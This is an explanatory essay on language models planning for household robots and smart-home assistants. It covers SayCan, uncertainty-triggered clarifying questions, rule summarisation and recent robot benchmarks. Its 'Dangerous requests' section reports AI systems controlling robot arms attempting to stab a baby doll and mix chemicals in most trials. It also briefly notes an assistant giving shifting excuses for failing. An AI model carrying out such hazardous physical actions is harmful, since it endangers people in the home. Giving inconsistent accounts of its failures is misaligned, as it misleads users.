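The time row contains a hidden constraint. Emptying every cupboard to sort the contents is a good way to tidy a kitchen, but an hour before a party it makes the room messier. A model can infer this from its training if the constraint comes up in its reasoning, as with the car that has to be at the car wash.

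Some knowledge could come from more than one column. A camera that watched the kitchen for a month might show that only Grandpa uses the blue mug, but it wouldn't show that the cupboard handle comes off until somebody pulled it off. It can be hard to see whether the glasses in a dishwasher are clean or only rinsed, so the person who loaded it may have to say which.

CORGI and LIA had to ask their users about such things, and a robot would too. It doesn't need the whole page at once. It could wipe surfaces and stack plates first, since people can easily undo those, and ask before it throws anything away, washes anything fragile or forces a door.

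### Voice assistants

Most homes with an assistant have a speaker or a phone, not a robot. Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) worked for years by matching what people said to a list of commands that developers had defined. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became

SetTimer(duration = 10 minutes)

The program had to recognise the command and fill in the blank. If a request wasn't on the list, the assistant apologised or searched the web. But a phrase that worked once would generally work again.

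Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses language models, in February 2025, and Google began to offer Gemini for Home that October. In an assistant of this kind, the model has the user's request in its context along with the available devices and functions, and writes the command itself:

SetLight(room = kitchen, brightness = 30)

A language model lets people make requests for which no developer has defined a command, such as "make the kitchen nice for the guests". It can also fail in new ways, such as by naming a device that doesn't exist or producing a different command for the same words the next day.

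Reviewers who lived with these products ran into such problems. In December 2025 Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote in The Verge that since the upgrade to Alexa+, the assistant had failed to run a coffee machine reliably and gave a different excuse nearly every time. A month earlier, Julian Chokkattu reported in Wired that Gemini kept calling a dog a cat in its descriptions of home camera footage. Telling the assistant "we have no cat" helps only if the model that describes the footage has that sentence in its context. Apple had delayed its more personal Siri in March 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the new features worked properly only two thirds to 80 per cent of the time.

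HomeBench, which Silin Li and colleagues published in 2025, includes impossible instructions, such as ones for a device the home doesn't have, to test systematically how models handle them. GPT-4o failed every instruction that covered several devices and contained only impossible operations. It acted as if the missing devices existed, much as models in the car wash experiments acted as if there were requirements that didn't exist. All of this evidence is about a year old or older, and current models would probably do better, but people will compare an assistant with a light switch, which works nearly every time.

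Stankovic describes a talking agent for an elderly person who lives alone. He would use a language model to understand speech and formal constraints for things like the maximum dose of a drug. The agent should also be able to revise its conclusions as it gets more data. For example, an agent that tracks meals may at first confuse making coffee with cooking, because both begin with similar movements. For daily life, he wants the agent to offer several suggestions and let the person choose. In an emergency, it should act, for instance by calling an ambulance or turning off the stove.

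This division is sensible because a dose, unlike "a nice lunch", is a number that a pharmacist can supply. Stankovic does not say what the agent should do when the person's own common sense is wrong.

### How a language model plans for a robot

A language model that has only read about kitchens may suggest a vacuum cleaner for a spilt drink in a room that has none. In 2022 Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google dealt with this problem in SayCan. Their robot had a fixed list of several hundred skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". At each step, the system gave every skill a score:

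score = p(the skill is a useful next step | the request) × p(the skill will succeed | what the robot sees)

The language model supplied the first probability, based on how likely the skill's description was to be the next line of a plan. A separate network, trained on robot experience, supplied the second. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. If only the sponge is within reach, the second network might give the vacuum cleaner 0.01 and the sponge 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.005 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot would pick up the sponge. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added it to the plan and scored the list again.

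On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84 per cent of the time and completed it 74 per cent of the time. In a real office kitchen, its planning rate fell slightly to 81 per cent, while its completion rate fell further, to 60 per cent.

SayCan could pick the wrong skill without showing any doubt. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues added a way for the robot to ask the user. In one example, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the user wants "the bowl" in the microwave. The language model writes several possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold, and asks the user if more than one remains.

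The threshold comes from practice tasks with known answers. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the researchers set it so that the correct action passed in slightly more than 90 per cent of those tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, this guarantees that

P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 0.9

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model scores the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both options and asks which to use. Anyone who knows about microwaves would choose plastic, so a robot with a better model would ask less often. The guarantee also depends on new tasks resembling the practice ones, and tasks in a stranger's kitchen may not resemble them.

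Planning in a shared home is harder because someone else keeps moving things. In PARTNR, a benchmark from Meta, people and language models do chores together in simulated houses. With a model from 2024 as a partner, people needed about 10% more steps than they did alone. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes PARTNR's researchers, who found that the models coordinated poorly, lost track of tasks and didn't recover from errors.

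Newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without depending on a list of skills. Google pairs its VLA with a second model that reasons about the job as a whole. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes this planner as handling video understanding, task order and cooperation between robots. A household's page of rules would naturally go into the planner's context.

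### House rules and new objects

TidyBot, a robot that Jimmy Wu and colleagues presented in 2023, can extend a resident's tidying preferences to things the resident never mentioned. The resident describes a few examples, saying for instance that yellow shirts go in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarises them as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. When the robot picks up a white sock, a vision model matches it to one of the categories in the rule, and the robot puts it in the drawer.

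Across 96 text scenarios, the rules gave the right place for 91.2 per cent of new objects. The real robot put away 85 per cent of objects correctly. The resident can also check a summarised rule more easily than a list of examples. If they actually sort by season, they can say so before the robot puts a white winter jumper in with the T-shirts.

Residents can also correct a robot while it works. In 2023, Lihan Zha and colleagues applied MemPrompt's idea to robots, building a system that draws a general lesson from each spoken correction, stores it and retrieves it for similar tasks. The system needed about half as many corrections as methods in which a language model wrote the robot's code directly, and after two rounds it needed few or none.

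Even knowledge of how to handle an object can sometimes be put into a sentence. In October 2026 the organisers of RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, had general-purpose models control robots. In one task, a model recognised a pot but held it too awkwardly to lift it, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When told to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. The model surely had this information already, since any cookery text implies it. As in the couch experiment, stating the fact got the model to use it. But this is one example without a success rate.

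### Results from late 2026

Google DeepMind released its newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks in its laboratories, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous model's in relative terms, and the robot worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

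The absolute success rates are more informative for a home. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the rate for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29 to 75 per cent. Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 per cent, and closing a toolbox lid from 0 to 93 per cent.

The best-known success rate, 96 per cent, comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that Google hasn't said how many trials there were or how long they lasted. The brackets and bins are also the same every day. Even at that rate, a robot putting away 30 things in a kitchen would finish without a mistake only 29 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

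General-purpose language models did surprisingly well in a simulation two weeks later. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. The model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

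GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no run ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

The models were told to put the dish in the rack and to put all the laundry in the machine. These instructions were complete, with no house rule missing. The models failed at chores that a ten-year-old can do without being able to explain how, and Polanyi would have expected them to have trouble with such chores.

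These results will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Two language models now lead Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built only for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

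### Dangerous requests

A household robot also has to recognize when to refuse a request. In September 2026 the group Robocurve gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to do five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*). The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

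A model might have reasoned that nobody would get hurt because a doll isn't a baby. That excuse is weaker for chemicals. Two of the systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could surely explain in a chat why people shouldn't mix bleach with other cleaners.

Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits, which seems right for a home. A resident can tell a robot to "be gentle with the cat", but limits such as a cap on the gripper's force or a lock on the medicine cabinet work whether or not the model follows instructions. Such limits suit only the few household rules that have no exceptions.

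### Are words enough once the robot can see?

On an optimistic view, a robot that sees well could handle nearly everything else with a language model and a page of house rules. General models have overtaken dedicated ones in Playground's ranking, and in RoboColiseum they are better at following instructions and understanding space. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that language models may soon be able to operate any physical robot, although they are still slow between commands and less reliable than proven robotic systems.

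*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* includes a dissenting view from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at MIT: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." It also includes a warning from Japanese care homes, where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients and usually stopped using them within days.

Researchers on this side want the robot to have a model of how the physical world behaves. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained one, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given the current scene and a possible action, it predicts a compact description of the scene that would follow. To plan, the robot tries out many actions in the model and chooses the one that minimises

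distance(predicted scene after the action, goal scene)

It repeats this after every movement. With this method, robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Nobody had to state that a cup falls when you let go of it. But the goal was given as a picture, which can't show that the blue mug is Grandpa's.

Davis and Marcus would rather build explicit knowledge of objects, space and time into machines. Recent successes have mostly come from training instead. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he had expected robots to need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter. One company's robots did both using only cameras, after people had guided them through each task hundreds of times.

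The contests also show the limits of general models without such training. In RoboColiseum, all four lost to a dedicated robot model at tasks like opening doors and pouring. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. For now the evidence favours using a language model to work out which mug and which shelf the resident means, and leaving the grip to a trained controller.

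Better vision might still shift that boundary. Removing depth information from GPT-6 Astra's controls in RoboColiseum lowered its success at following instructions from 90 to 80 per cent, and every model did worse with noisy images. A simulator stores the exact position of every object. If researchers gave a language model those positions and it still couldn't load the washing machine, they could rule out poor vision as the main cause.
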